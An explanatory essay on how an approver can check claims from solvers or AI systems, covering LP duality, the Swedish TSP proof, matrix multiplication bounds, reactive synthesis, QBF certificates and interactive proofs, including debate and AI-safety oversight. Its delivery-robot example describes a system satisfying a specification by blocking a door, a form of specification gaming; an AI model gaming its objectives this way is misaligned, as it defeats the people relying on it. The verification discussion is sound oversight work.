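The approver must also be able to read the whole table. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that even in enormous games, a mix of relatively few settings can come close to the best mix. Against 2^60 possible attacks, there is a list of about 8,300 settings that, used equally often, comes within five percentage points of the best mix. But somebody still has to find the list and show that it works against every attack, so the claim still contains one "for every".

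### The gap that whole numbers leave

Suppose two nurses each have 12 hours left this week, and three 8-hour shifts need cover. The nurses have the 24 hours needed in total, and a linear program would give each nurse one and a half shifts. If shifts can't be split, each nurse can take only one, and the third shift stays empty. Hall's theorem doesn't apply, because one nurse may take several shifts.

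Weak duality still holds when the quantities must be whole numbers, so multipliers can still prove bounds. But strong duality fails, so the best bound may not match the best solution. Here the linear program allows three covered shifts, but the true maximum is two.

Rounding can close such gaps. Under the hour limit, a nurse can take at most 12/8 = 1.5 shifts, and since the number of shifts is whole, at most 1. A new limit of this kind, which all whole-number solutions satisfy but some fractional ones don't, is called a cutting plane. When every variable is 0 or 1, repeatedly combining and rounding limits can eventually prove any true bound. But Pudlák showed in 1997 that some bounds need exponentially long proofs of this kind, and if some other method always gave short proofs, NP would equal coNP.

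### The tour of Sweden

The travelling salesman problem has such a gap. In *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem*, Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson (1954) nevertheless proved that a tour of 49 American cities was the shortest by road. There were about 6 × 10^60 other tours, too many to compare one by one, so they used linear programming with extra conditions.

A small map shows how a lower bound on the length of a round trip works. Six towns lie in two groups of three. Towns in the same group are 2 km apart, and two towns in each group each face a town in the other group, 10 km away. A circle with a radius of 1 km fits around each town, and a strip 8 km wide fits between the groups, without overlapping. Every round trip must enter and leave each circle, which takes at least 2 km per town, and cross the strip twice, which takes at least 16 km. No round trip can therefore be shorter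 than 6·2 + 16 = 28 km, and one of exactly 28 km exists. The radii and the width of the strip act as multipliers in the dual of a linear program.

On large maps, the best circles and strips usually leave a gap. Programs then add more cutting planes. They also split the problem into parts, such as tours that use a certain link and tours that don't, and calculate a bound for each. They stop working on a part once its bound rules out any tour shorter than the best known one.

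This is how researchers solved the Swedish problem with 24,978 places. Their log, the University of Waterloo's *SW24978*, begins in August 2001 with a tour of 855,683 units and, two days later, a lower bound of 855,331. At that time, they knew only that the tour was at most 352 units too long, though it was actually 86 units too long. Several people improved the tour before Helsgaun found the optimal one, which is 855,597 units long.

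The proof then took one long run of cutting planes and five runs that also split the problem. University of Waterloo gives these figures.

| Stage | Lower bound | Distance below the tour, in units | Parts examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| cutting planes only | 855,391.17 | 206 | 1 |
| run 1 | 855,493 | 104 | 2,011 |
| run 2 | 855,528 | 69 | 2,965 |
| run 3 | 855,579 | 18 | 10,355 |
| run 4 | 855,583 | 14 | 14,367 |
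| run 5 | 855,597 | 0 | 167,263 |

Each run started from a stronger linear program that included cutting planes found in earlier runs. The fifth run finished in January 2004. The log dates the result to 20 May because the team first checked all 14,827,429 cutting planes it had used, apart from one standard type. A single invalid cutting plane could have excluded a shorter tour without anyone noticing.

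The tour is about 72,500 km long, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tour of Sweden*, so a unit is about 85 metres. Before the first run, the researchers knew that no tour could be more than about 17 km shorter than the one they had. A delivery company would have stopped long before the fifth run, which removed the last 14 units of uncertainty (just over 1 km) and examined more than five times as many parts as the other four runs together.

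### What to ask for

An approver who receives a solution should also ask for a bound and the gap between the two. Eurasia Review suggests that buyers of routing software require a record of the route, the constraints it meets, its cost and any lower bound that others can check. If the program stops at a deadline, the record should show how much improvement may remain, or note that no bound is available. The approver should also ask for the evidence behind the bound, such as the multipliers and cutting planes, so that the bound can be verified.

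A wide gap may come from a weak bound rather than a bad solution, as it did in Sweden in 2001. Percentages can also make a gap look smaller than it is. If a plan costs 1,000,000 and 950,000 of that is wages that no plan can avoid, a 1% gap is 10,000, or a fifth of the 50,000 that planning can change.

When a vendor offers no bound, the approver can often calculate one by dropping the whole-number requirement and running an ordinary linear programming solver. If this bound is close to the value of the vendor's solution, no other solution can be much better.

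### Matrix multiplication

Researchers sometimes want a bound that holds for all possible algorithms, not just for the solutions to one problem. For matrix multiplication, the gap between the best known algorithm and the best lower bound stayed wide for decades. The exponent ω describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows with n. The school method gives an exponent of 3. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that 2-by-2 matrices need eight multiplications, and discovered that seven are enough. Used repeatedly, his method gives an exponent of about 2.81. By 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, but the best lower bound was still 2, which follows from the n² entries in the answer.

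OpenAI now claims that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. A manuscript dated 2 October 2026 gave a method with this exponent for the complex numbers. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* reports that on 24 November the company published *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which claims a matching lower bound and extends the result to every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). An unnamed internal model wrote the paper.

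According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the paper argues that any arithmetic circuit for the task needs at least

n^(9/4) / 2

multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are free. The proof is by contradiction. It considers the task of checking that none of several separate lists contains a repeated entry. A multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 would shrink the circuits for this task below a known minimum size.

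A companion paper explains the geometry behind the bound using Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum. Wigderson and Zuiddam (2025) describe the theory's duality theorem as a vast generalization of linear programming duality. The theorem guarantees that the best lower bounds of a certain kind match the true exponent, but it doesn't give a way to find them.

The evidence is incomplete. OpenAI's Lean proof covers only circuits without division, while the paper allows division. This omission probably matters little for the real and complex numbers, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division can't reduce the number of multiplications here when the field is infinite. But Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* notes that nobody had announced an independent review as of 25 November, and that OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw results that may contain problems.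 The company had already withdrawn three of its October papers over a sign error, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. Zvi (2026) points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that those three came from a group without Lean proofs. The new paper's partial Lean proof therefore counts in its favour.

Even if the proof is right, it closes the gap only in the exponent. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the new bound is about 3 million multiplications, while Strassen's method uses about 282 million. For 4-by-4 matrices the bound is 12, which is less than the 16 entries in the product, so it doesn't help decide whether AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications are the fewest possible.

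## Asking for a strategy or a counter-strategy

The owner of the workshop in the linear program could ask for a plan or for multipliers that rule one out. Reactive synthesis offers a similar choice for systems that never stop running, such as lift controllers and network routers. The task is to build a system that meets a specification of how it must respond to its environment forever, or to show that no such system exists. The evidence is a strategy for the system in the first case and a counter-strategy for the environment in the second.

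### Church's problem

The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957. At each step the environment sends an input and the system answers with an output. A formula, called the specification, defines which infinite sequences of inputs and outputs are acceptable. The specification is realizable if some system satisfies it whatever the environment sends.

Suppose inputs and outputs are single bits, and the specification is "each output equals the next input". Every input sequence has a correct output sequence, the same sequence moved one step earlier. If the inputs are 0, 1, 1, 0, the outputs should begin 1, 1, 0. But no system can guarantee correct outputs, because it must send each output before it sees the next input. The environment can defeat every system by the second step with a one-line counter-strategy: "send the opposite of the last output".

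A company can therefore pair every recorded input sequence with a correct response and still have no working system. Tests of trading programs on old prices go wrong this way when the program can read the next day's price in the file.

Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 for specifications that finite automata can check. They treated it as an infinite game between system and environment, a view that *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (2007) traces to McNaughton. One player always has a winning strategy in these games, which isn't true of all infinite games. Büchi and Landweber's algorithm determines which player has one and constructs a winning strategy that a finite-state machine can follow. So when no system can meet the specification, the environment has a finite-state counter-strategy.

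### From a specification to a strategy

Most tools take specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to "and", "or" and "not". The standard algorithm has four steps, shown below for the specification "each output equals the next input".

1. Translate the specification into an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs as they arrive. This one needs four states: "start", "next input must be 0", "next input must be 1" and "failed".
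2. Turn the automaton into a game. At each step the environment picks an input, the system picks an output, and the automaton moves to its next state.
3. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the system can win. "Failed" is lost. "Next input must be 0" is also lost, because the environment can send 1, and the same goes for "next input must be 1". Every output from "start" leads to one of these two states, so the winning region is empty.
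4. Read off the winner's moves. The environment sends 1 when the input must be 0, and 0 when it must be 1, which is the one-line counter-strategy again.

For "each output equals the previous input", the middle two states would be "next output must be 0" and "next output must be 1". The system can always send the required bit, so it wins from every state except "failed", and its strategy needs one bit of memory.

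The automaton has to be deterministic, meaning that the inputs and outputs so far fix its state. A nondeterministic automaton may guess what will happen later, and a player who had to guess during the game could lose a winnable game. McNaughton showed in 1966 how to remove the guessing, and *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) calls his result the crucial ingredient in Büchi and Landweber's solution. The deterministic automaton can be much larger, however.

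Some tools avoid building the whole automaton. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a program that alternates between extending the automaton and testing whether the part built so far is enough to decide the game. The program uses machine learning to choose which moves to explore first. A bad choice slows the program down but can't make its answer wrong. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz and Zhu, 2026) describes a tool that also solves the game while building the automaton, for tasks that the system must eventually finish.

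### Parity games

Finding the winning region was easy in these examples because a violation happens at a definite moment. The requirement "every request eventually gets a grant" has no such moment, since a grant that hasn't come yet may still come. Parity automata handle this by assigning each state a number. The system wins if the largest number that comes up infinitely often is even. Here, states where no request is waiting get a 2, and states where a request is waiting get a 1. If the system keeps clearing its requests, the 2 comes up infinitely often and the system wins. If some request is never granted, eventually only the 1 comes up and the system loses.

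A parity game consists of numbered dots joined by arrows, and each dot belongs to the player who moves from it. From every dot, exactly one player can force a win, and that player can do so by taking the same arrow each time play returns to a given dot. A winning strategy can therefore be written as a list with one arrow for each of the winner's dots. The approver can check it in polynomial time by deleting the winner's other arrows and confirming that no loop reachable from the start has a largest number that favours the loser.

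So in a game with a million dots, the winner has a certificate of at most a million arrows. This puts the problem in both NP and coNP. *A Recursive Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (2021) cites a stronger result, that a suitable checker accepts exactly one certificate for each answer.

Finding the certificate may take longer. In 2017 Calude, Jain, Khoussainov, Li and Stephan published the first quasi-polynomial algorithm. Later versions need about

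n^(O(log(1 + d/log n)))

steps for n dots and d different numbers. If d is at most log n, the exponent is bounded by a constant and the time is polynomial. Otherwise it can grow faster than any polynomial, though much more slowly than 2^n. For 1,024 dots, n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, which is still hopeless.

The new algorithms have been more useful in theory than in practice. Fearnley, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *An Ordered Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasi Polynomial Time*, reduced memory use to almost linear and tested a first implementation on small examples. Parys (2019), in *Parity Games*, notes that the quasi-polynomial algorithms ran very slowly, while Zielonka's much simpler algorithm was the fastest in practice despite an exponential worst case. He modified Zielonka's algorithm to make its worst case quasi-polynomial too.

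*Attractors Is All You Need* (2025), a preprint, claims to solve parity games in polynomial time. The claim needs independent confirmation. Eight months after the preprint appeared, the programme of the SYNT 2026 workshop still included a talk on quasi-polynomial algorithms for games of this type.

### What the specification language costs

The certificate is small compared with the game, but the game can be far larger than the specification. An LTL formula of length n can need an automaton with about 2^(2^n) states. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that deciding whether an LTL specification is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete, where 2EXPTIME allows time 2^(2^p(n)) for a polynomial p. The problem therefore can't be solved in EXPTIME, and this doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

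Engineers can reduce the computation needed by writing specifications in a restricted form. The best known is GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. Each list can contain starting conditions, rules for single steps, and events that must happen again and again. If the assumptions hold, the guarantees must hold. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed in 2006 how to solve such specifications in time proportional to N³, where N is the number of states.

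This is polynomial in the number of states, and 40 yes-or-no variables already give about a trillion states. The form can describe many hardware controllers.

### Checking a counter-strategy

A counter-strategy is a machine that reads the system's outputs and produces inputs. The approver can give it to a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a machine. The checker searches for a sequence of outputs that meets the specification against the counter-strategy. If none exists, the specification is unrealizable. As with any fixed policy, only one kind of quantifier is left to check. If the machine's states are listed explicitly, the checking time grows linearly with the number of states, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the specification.

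Engineers can also run a counter-strategy against their own design to see how it fails. If the design and the counter-strategy both have finitely many states, the run must eventually repeat, so a finite beginning and a loop describe the whole run. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, gives the example of the specification "a is eventually true", where a is an input. The environment keeps a false forever, so the loop is a single step.

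For this specification, Spot's synthesis tool, ltlsynt, prints only UNREALIZABLE. It prints a circuit only when the specification is realizable. Its makers designed it with the annual synthesis competition in mind, and the competition judges circuits only for realizable specifications. Křetínský and colleagues made SemML 2.0 output counter-strategies as well. A bare "unrealizable" could come from a bug, and it doesn't help an engineer find the missing assumption.

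Some counter-strategies are too large for a model checker. Suppose the system outputs 20-bit numbers, one per step, and then queries once whether a particular number has already appeared. The specification holds only if the environment answers wrongly. The environment can always answer correctly, so no system meets the specification. To do so, it must store which of the 1,048,576 possible numbers have appeared. That takes about a million bits, and a machine with one state for each possible memory has 2^1,048,576 states. The specification is short, since each extra bit in the numbers adds only a few symbols to the formula.

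"Keep a list of the numbers and look up the one in question" describes the same counter-strategy in a sentence, and it is easy to see why it works. An approver who receives a huge machine should ask whether there is a similarly short argument for why it works. There may not be one, because small strategies don't always exist.

### Response functions for quantified formulas

A quantified Boolean formula (QBF) is the finite counterpart of such a game, and here too a solver can output a strategy for whichever side wins. If the formula is true, the strategy consists of Skolem functions, which compute each "there exists" variable from the "for every" variables before it. If the formula is false, the strategy consists of Herbrand functions, which compute each "for every" variable from the "there exists" variables before it.

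For the true formula "there is an a such that for every b there is a c with (a or b) and (b or c) and (not b or not c)", the Skolem functions are a = 1 and c = not b. Substituting them gives

(1 or b) and (b or not b) and (not b or b),

which is true for both values of b. For the false formula "for all x1, x2 there is a y with (x1 or y) and (x2 or not y)", the Herbrand functions are the constants x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, which leave no y that works.

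The substitution leaves a coNP question, which an ordinary SAT solver can settle. The check can still take exponential time if the functions are complicated, but SAT solvers handle many large formulas well. If the functions are wrong, the solver returns an assignment on which they fail.

Reichl, Slivovsky and Szeider (2021), in *Certified DQBF Solving by Definition Extraction*, use these failures to repair the functions, as in counterexample-guided synthesis. Their solver also handles formulas in which each response may depend only on certain challenges, as when two operators at different sites must react to separate alarms without talking to each other. When such a formula is true, the solver can output the functions with almost no extra computation.

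Other solvers extract the functions from a proof. The method in *Solving QBF by Abstraction* (2016) takes time proportional to the length of the proof and produces functions of proportional size. But the proof may be exponentially long, and *SAT-Based Methods for Circuit Synthesis* (2014) reports intermediate files of hundreds of gigabytes. The same paper and *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) reduce the resources needed by negating the formula, since proofs of falsity are often smaller. A system's response rules are then Herbrand functions of a false formula instead of Skolem functions of a true one.

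Certificates were scarce for a long time. *The QBF Gallery* (2015) had only one proof-producing solver and two extraction tools to evaluate. Even *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) could obtain certificates mostly for false formulas. That paper also gives a way to prove that you hold a valid certificate without revealing it, which could help a company whose strategy is a trade secret.

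### The synthesis competition and language models

SYNTCOMP, the annual reactive synthesis competition, runs tools on a large set of specifications and counts how many they solve. The 2025 LTL set had 1,586 specifications. SYNT scheduled the 2026 results for 25 July, but Křetínský's group had already published new results on the 2025 set that spring. Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues had too, in *Natural Synthesis* (2026), which combines language models with a model checker.

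| Method | Specifications solved |
|---|---|
| ltlsynt, winner of the 2025 competition | 1,297 |
| SemML, second in 2025 | 1,295 |
| SemML 2.0, producing circuits, in its developers' test | 1,375 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first attempt | 1,193 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after up to two corrections | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5, first attempt | 1,392 |
| GPT-5.5, after up to two corrections | 1,467 |

The difference between first and second place in the competition means little. Křetínský and colleagues report that new specifications triggered a crash in SemML that was trivial to fix, and that ltlsynt hadn't changed since 2024. In their own test, four conventional tools all solved 924 of the specifications within ten seconds each, and none of the four solved another 128 within half an hour. That left only about 530 that could separate the tools.

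Schmitt and colleagues removed comments and names from the specifications so that a model couldn't use them as hints. The model had to write a circuit in the hardware language Verilog, either one that meets the specification or one for the environment that proves the specification unrealizable. The model checker tested the circuit for up to ten minutes. If it found a violation, the model received the failing run and tried again. Of GPT-5.5's 1,392 first-attempt solutions, 752 were for unrealizable specifications, so it was at least as good at finding counter-strategies as at finding systems.

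Two months earlier, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) had reached a less favourable conclusion in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* Conventional tools matched or beat GPT-5 in all four areas they tested, and in reactive synthesis GPT-5 solved 229 specifications. But they ran it only once per problem, without corrections, and used only realizable specifications. They also asked for gate-level circuits, which are longer and harder to write than Verilog. The amount of reasoning also matters, since GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications with reasoning switched off.

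The comparison with conventional tools is also uneven. Schmitt and colleagues compare their results with the 2025 competition, where the best tool solved 170 fewer problems than GPT-5.5. SemML 2.0 solved 92 fewer, but on different hardware and with different time limits. Even so, GPT-5.5's total of 1,467 is slightly more than the four conventional tools solved between them in Křetínský's test.

The approver needs to trust the model checker, the programs that translate the circuit for it, and the specification. As with AlphaEvolve's multiplication method, the approver doesn't need to trust the language model.

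This protection doesn't extend to circuits that must work for any number of clients. Even checking such a circuit is undecidable, so Schmitt and colleagues tested each circuit at every number of clients up to the largest in the competition. GPT-5.5's circuits passed for about 36 of 57 specifications. A failure at any number would have shown that a circuit was wrong, but a circuit that passes at 27 clients could still fail at 28.

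### Realizable but wrong

A system can meet its specification and still be useless. Suppose a delivery robot's specification is "if the door opens again and again, parcels arrive again and again", and the door can't open while the robot leans against it. A robot that leans against the door forever makes the assumption false, so it meets the specification without delivering anything, and it will pass model checking.

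The approver can use the same tools to check whether the robot has a strategy that forces the assumption to fail while the environment obeys its other rules. If such a strategy exists, the specification allows the robot to block the door. One repair is to weaken the assumption to "again and again, the door is open or the robot is in its way". Blocking the door then no longer makes the assumption false, so the robot still has to deliver.

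Random tests can miss the problem because they often violate the assumptions, and the guarantees then don't apply. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) tested a program that infers specifications from recorded behaviour. It therefore used a solver to generate half of the test runs so that they satisfied the assumptions. The other half were generated randomly and often violated them.

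A small slip can reverse the answer. Křetínský and colleagues illustrate realizability with a system that must grant each request one step later, which is easy. But the printed example lists the request as the system's signal and the grant as the environment's. The system would then have to predict the environment's next move, as in "each output equals the next input", so the specification would be unrealizable.

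Language models can also write the specification, but then the error may be in the specification. Schmitt and colleagues described 57 formal specifications in plain English and had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate the descriptions back. On average over three runs, about nine translations were provably equivalent to the originals and about nine were provably different. Thirteen still had syntax errors after three attempts, and the equivalence check timed out on the other 26.

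Schmitt and colleagues then had the model build circuits from its own translations. About 34 circuits passed the check against the translated specification, but only about 26 of those also passed against the original. They conclude that changes of meaning are not a dominant problem. For an approver, though, a failure rate of about a quarter is high, even if some circuits failed only because the English was ambiguous or the checker ran out of time. Someone who knows what the system is for should read the formal specification before anyone relies on the proof.

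## Questioning a single prover: interactive proofs for polynomial space

A certificate, a list of multipliers and a strategy are all documents that the approver can check without help. For many true claims, nobody knows of a document short enough to read. The approver can instead check such a claim by questioning whoever makes it, provided the questions are random and the approver accepts a tiny risk of error.

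An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover, who may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, who has polynomial time and can toss coins. Both know the claim. After polynomially many messages, the verifier accepts or rejects. The protocol must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover (one that follows the protocol) always gets the verifier to accept.
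- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover gets the verifier to accept, except with a small probability.

Soundness holds against provers of any ability, including an AI system far more capable than the approver. If a false claim has a one in three chance of getting through, ten runs with fresh coin flips reduce that chance to about one in 59,000.

Interactive proofs need the verifier's coins to go beyond NP. Without them, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, and that transcript would be a certificate.

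### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published the central technique, the sum-check protocol, in 1990. It lets a prover show how many assignments satisfy a formula. A critic of a Π2 claim can therefore use it to prove that, for a bad x, no assignment satisfies the formula.

Four of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3). If x1 is 0, x2 must be 1 and x3 can be either value. If x1 is 1, x3 must be 1 and x2 can be either value.

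Both sides first turn the formula into a polynomial. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. These rules give the usual results for 0s and 1s, and the formula becomes

P(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x1 + x1x3).

The number of satisfying assignments is the sum of P over all eight assignments. But P also has a value at inputs such as x1 = 3, where the formula is undefined, and the verifier's questions use such inputs. To keep the numbers short, both sides calculate modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The prime must be larger than the number of assignments, so that different counts have different remainders. Here p = 101 is large enough.

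In the first round, the prover leaves x1 open, writes X for it, and adds up P over the four values of x2 and x3. The honest message is

(1 + X)(2 − X) = 2 + X − X².

The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are both 2, and the verifier checks that they add up to 4, as claimed. The verifier then picks a random number r1. In the second round, the prover must justify the polynomial's value at r1 in the same way, with x1 fixed at r1 and x2 left open. The third round does the same for x3. At the end, the verifier computes P(r1, r2, r3) from the formula and compares the result with the last polynomial's value at r3.

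Now suppose a dishonest prover claims that there are 5 satisfying assignments. It can't send 2 + X − X², because the values at 0 and 1 have to add up to 5. It could send 2 + 2X − X², whose values are 2 and 3. The table follows both provers when the verifier's random numbers are 3, 5 and 2. (Negative numbers stand for their remainders, so −4 means 97.)

| Round | Honest message | Dishonest message | Random number | Honest value there | Dishonest value there |
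|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + X − X² | 2 + 2X − X² | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| 2 | −3 + 2X | −3 + 5X | 5 | 7 | 22 |
| 3 | 14 − 21X | 14 − 6X | 2 | −28 | 2 |

In each round, the dishonest prover's message passes the addition check, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to the false value from the round before. But P(3, 5, 2) is −28, so the verifier rejects the final value of 2.

The dishonest prover escapes only if its polynomial happens to agree with the honest one at the random number. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. P has degree 2 in x1 and degree 1 in x2 and x3, so the chance of escape is at most

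2/p + 1/p + 1/p = 4/p.

That is about 4% for p = 101. For p = 2^61 − 1, a prime that fits in one machine word, it is less than two in a billion billion. For a polynomial in n variables with degree at most d in each, the bound is nd/p.

In the midpoint game, a challenger who picked halves at random almost always missed the single forged step. A false count can also come from a single assignment, but polynomials spread the error over almost all p possible questions, so a random question will almost certainly hit it.

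The verifier must not reveal a random number before the prover has sent its polynomial. In the example, a dishonest prover who knew that the first number would be 0 could send 2 + 2X − X², which has the correct value at 0, and answer honestly from then on. A transcript is therefore no evidence for anyone who doubts that the questions were random, and a second approver has to ask new ones.

### From counting to alternation

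Sum-check alone covers the whole polynomial hierarchy, because Toda's theorem shows that an algorithm that can count satisfying assignments can decide every claim in the hierarchy. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to PSPACE.

In a quantified Boolean formula, "for every b" becomes the product of the values at b = 0 and b = 1. "There is a c" becomes the "or" of the values at c = 0 and c = 1, which is their sum minus their product. The formula then has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The conversation runs as before, from the outermost variable inwards, except that the verifier checks a product or an "or" instead of a sum.

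This creates a problem with degrees. Take the earlier example, "there is an a such that for every b there is a c with (a or b) and (b or c) and (not b or not c)". Write A for a + b − ab. Applying the rule for "there is a c" gives

A − A²b(1 − b).

The degree in a has risen from 1 to 2, and the degree in b from 3 to 4. In general, each quantifier can double the degrees of the remaining variables. After 60 quantifiers, a single message might have 2^60 coefficients, too many for the verifier to read.

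Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, replacing every power of a variable with the variable itself doesn't change an expression's value when its variables are 0 or 1. The expression above becomes a + b − ab. "For every b" then gives a · 1 = a, and "there is an a" gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the formula is true.

The replacement changes the polynomial's values at other numbers, so the verifier has to check it. The reduced polynomial in b is the straight line through the old polynomial's values at 0 and 1, so the prover sends the old polynomial in b. The verifier confirms that this line gives the claimed value, then picks a new random number for b. Alexander Shen introduced these extra rounds. Shamir had kept the degrees low with a more complicated method that rewrote the formula first. With 60 variables there are about 1,800 extra rounds, all with short messages.

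Conversely, a program with polynomial memory can calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. It explores the possible conversations depth first, averaging over the verifier's coin flips and taking the maximum over the prover's replies. Interactive proofs with one prover therefore exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result written IP = PSPACE.

So an AI system could in principle prove that it can respond well to an adaptive adversary for polynomially many turns. If that claim is false, a critic could prove that it is, because PSPACE is closed under complement. Neither proof reveals a strategy. For example, an approver who learns that White can force a win still doesn't know how, although the prover can name a first move and prove that the position after it is won.

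### What the honest prover has to compute

For a formula with 60 variables, the verifier reads 60 short polynomials. To send the first polynomial, the honest prover computes enough of its values to determine it, and each value is a sum over 2^59 assignments. At a billion assignments a second, each sum takes about 18 years.

Some of the prover's work is unavoidable. If honest provers could always answer in polynomial time, the verifier and prover together would be a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. But the standard prover is also slow on easy formulas. As *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) notes, the original protocol for unsatisfiable formulas essentially makes the prover compute the complete truth table. A good SAT solver often refutes a formula with thousands of variables in minutes, but the truth table for such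 a formula is too large to compute.

Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, built a faster prover from binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD represents a Boolean function as a graph that tests the variables in a fixed order and stores identical parts only once. A dot that tests x and leads to u when x = 0 and to v when x = 1 corresponds to the polynomial

(1 − x)·u + x·v.

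The graph therefore already contains a polynomial that the prover needs, and evaluating it at a random number takes one pass over the graph. The prover also needs the polynomials that arise between successive degree reductions. Couillard and colleagues found that these correspond exactly to the intermediate stages of the usual algorithm for combining two BDDs, so the prover gets them while solving the formula.

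Couillard and colleagues' program, blic, solved 96 of 172 competition formulas within ten minutes each. The best of three other solvers solved 98 but produced no certificates. Couillard and colleagues measured an overhead of 2.8 times the time taken to compute the BDDs. The verifier's risk of error never exceeded 10^−8.9, or about one in 800 million (the abstract's figure of 10^−10 is slightly too low).

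The verifier gains most on large instances. In the largest version of a domino game, the verifier took about a second and exchanged 132 megabytes with the prover. Another BDD-based solver produced a proof of about 7,500 megabytes, which took nearly an hour and a half to check. That solver and its checker are written in Python, which accounts for part of the difference in time.

This prover relies on BDDs, which can become exponentially large. Couillard and colleagues left out the competition's track of formulas with many variables because BDD-based solvers do badly on them. Most SAT solvers instead use resolution, which combines pairs of conditions into new ones until it reaches a contradiction. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) reports that these solvers' certificates have reached terabytes at recent competitions. It gives the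 first interactive protocol for a resolution procedure, the one by Davis and Putnam, but that procedure produces much longer proofs than modern solvers do. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* uses several provers to handle any resolution proof.

### Computations that the prover could afford

Often the prover has already done a long but feasible computation, and the approver only wants to avoid repeating it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced doubly-efficient interactive proofs for this purpose in 2008. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

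Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit arranged in layers. The prover starts with a claim about the output. Sum-check turns a claim about one layer into a claim about a random point of a polynomial that describes the layer below. After the last layer, only a claim about the input remains, which the verifier can check directly. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the running times for a circuit with S gates and D layers, if the circuit is regular enough to have a short description. The verifier's time grows with the length of the input plus D, apart from logarithmic factors, while the prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier can therefore check a wide, shallow computation quickly, even if it has billions of gates. In 2016 Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum showed that a constant number of rounds is enough for polynomial-time computations that use little memory.

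These proofs don't reduce the work of finding out whether a hard claim is true. Suppose the hospital's weekly roster has hour limits and up to ten people may be absent. If the manager's software has found a roster for each of the 1.2 billion patterns of absence, it can prove this to an approver who never sees most of the rosters. It can't do so if the search was too long to finish.

The approver should also ask what the computation establishes. A proof that a chess engine returned a score of +6 confirms that nobody altered the score, but White may still not be winning.

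The Othello result is a better candidate, and an interactive proof would spare other researchers the 1,300 core-years needed to repeat the search. But the prover would have to do more computation than the original search required. With a tenfold overhead, for example, it would need 13,000 core-years.

### When the computation consults a person

The sum-check verifier ends by evaluating P at a random point, which requires the formula. Suppose that a senior doctor, rather than a formula, decides whether the answer encoded by x1, x2 and x3 is acceptable. The doctor can judge the eight answers encoded by 0s and 1s, but a point such as (3, 5, 2) doesn't encode an answer.

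A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize. Richard Chang and six co-authors proved in 1994 that the two classes differ for almost every oracle.

Suppose the doctor would approve all 2^60 answers a system can give, and an honest prover convinces an approver of this claim. The approver may ask the doctor a million questions. Now suppose the doctor would instead reject one answer, chosen at random. The claim is then false, but a dishonest prover can send exactly what the honest one would have sent before the change. The approver notices only by asking about that answer, which has about a one in a trillion chance of happening, and otherwise accepts the false claim.

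Chen and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team therefore holds that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Debate does relativize, but it assumes that one of two competing provers is truthful. With a single prover, even cryptography can't provide efficient protocols in the general case. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that some computations with an oracle have no efficient single-prover protocol, even if dishonest provers are limited to polynomial time.

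### Robust computations, low-degree oracles and signatures

Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by restricting the computation or the oracle. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

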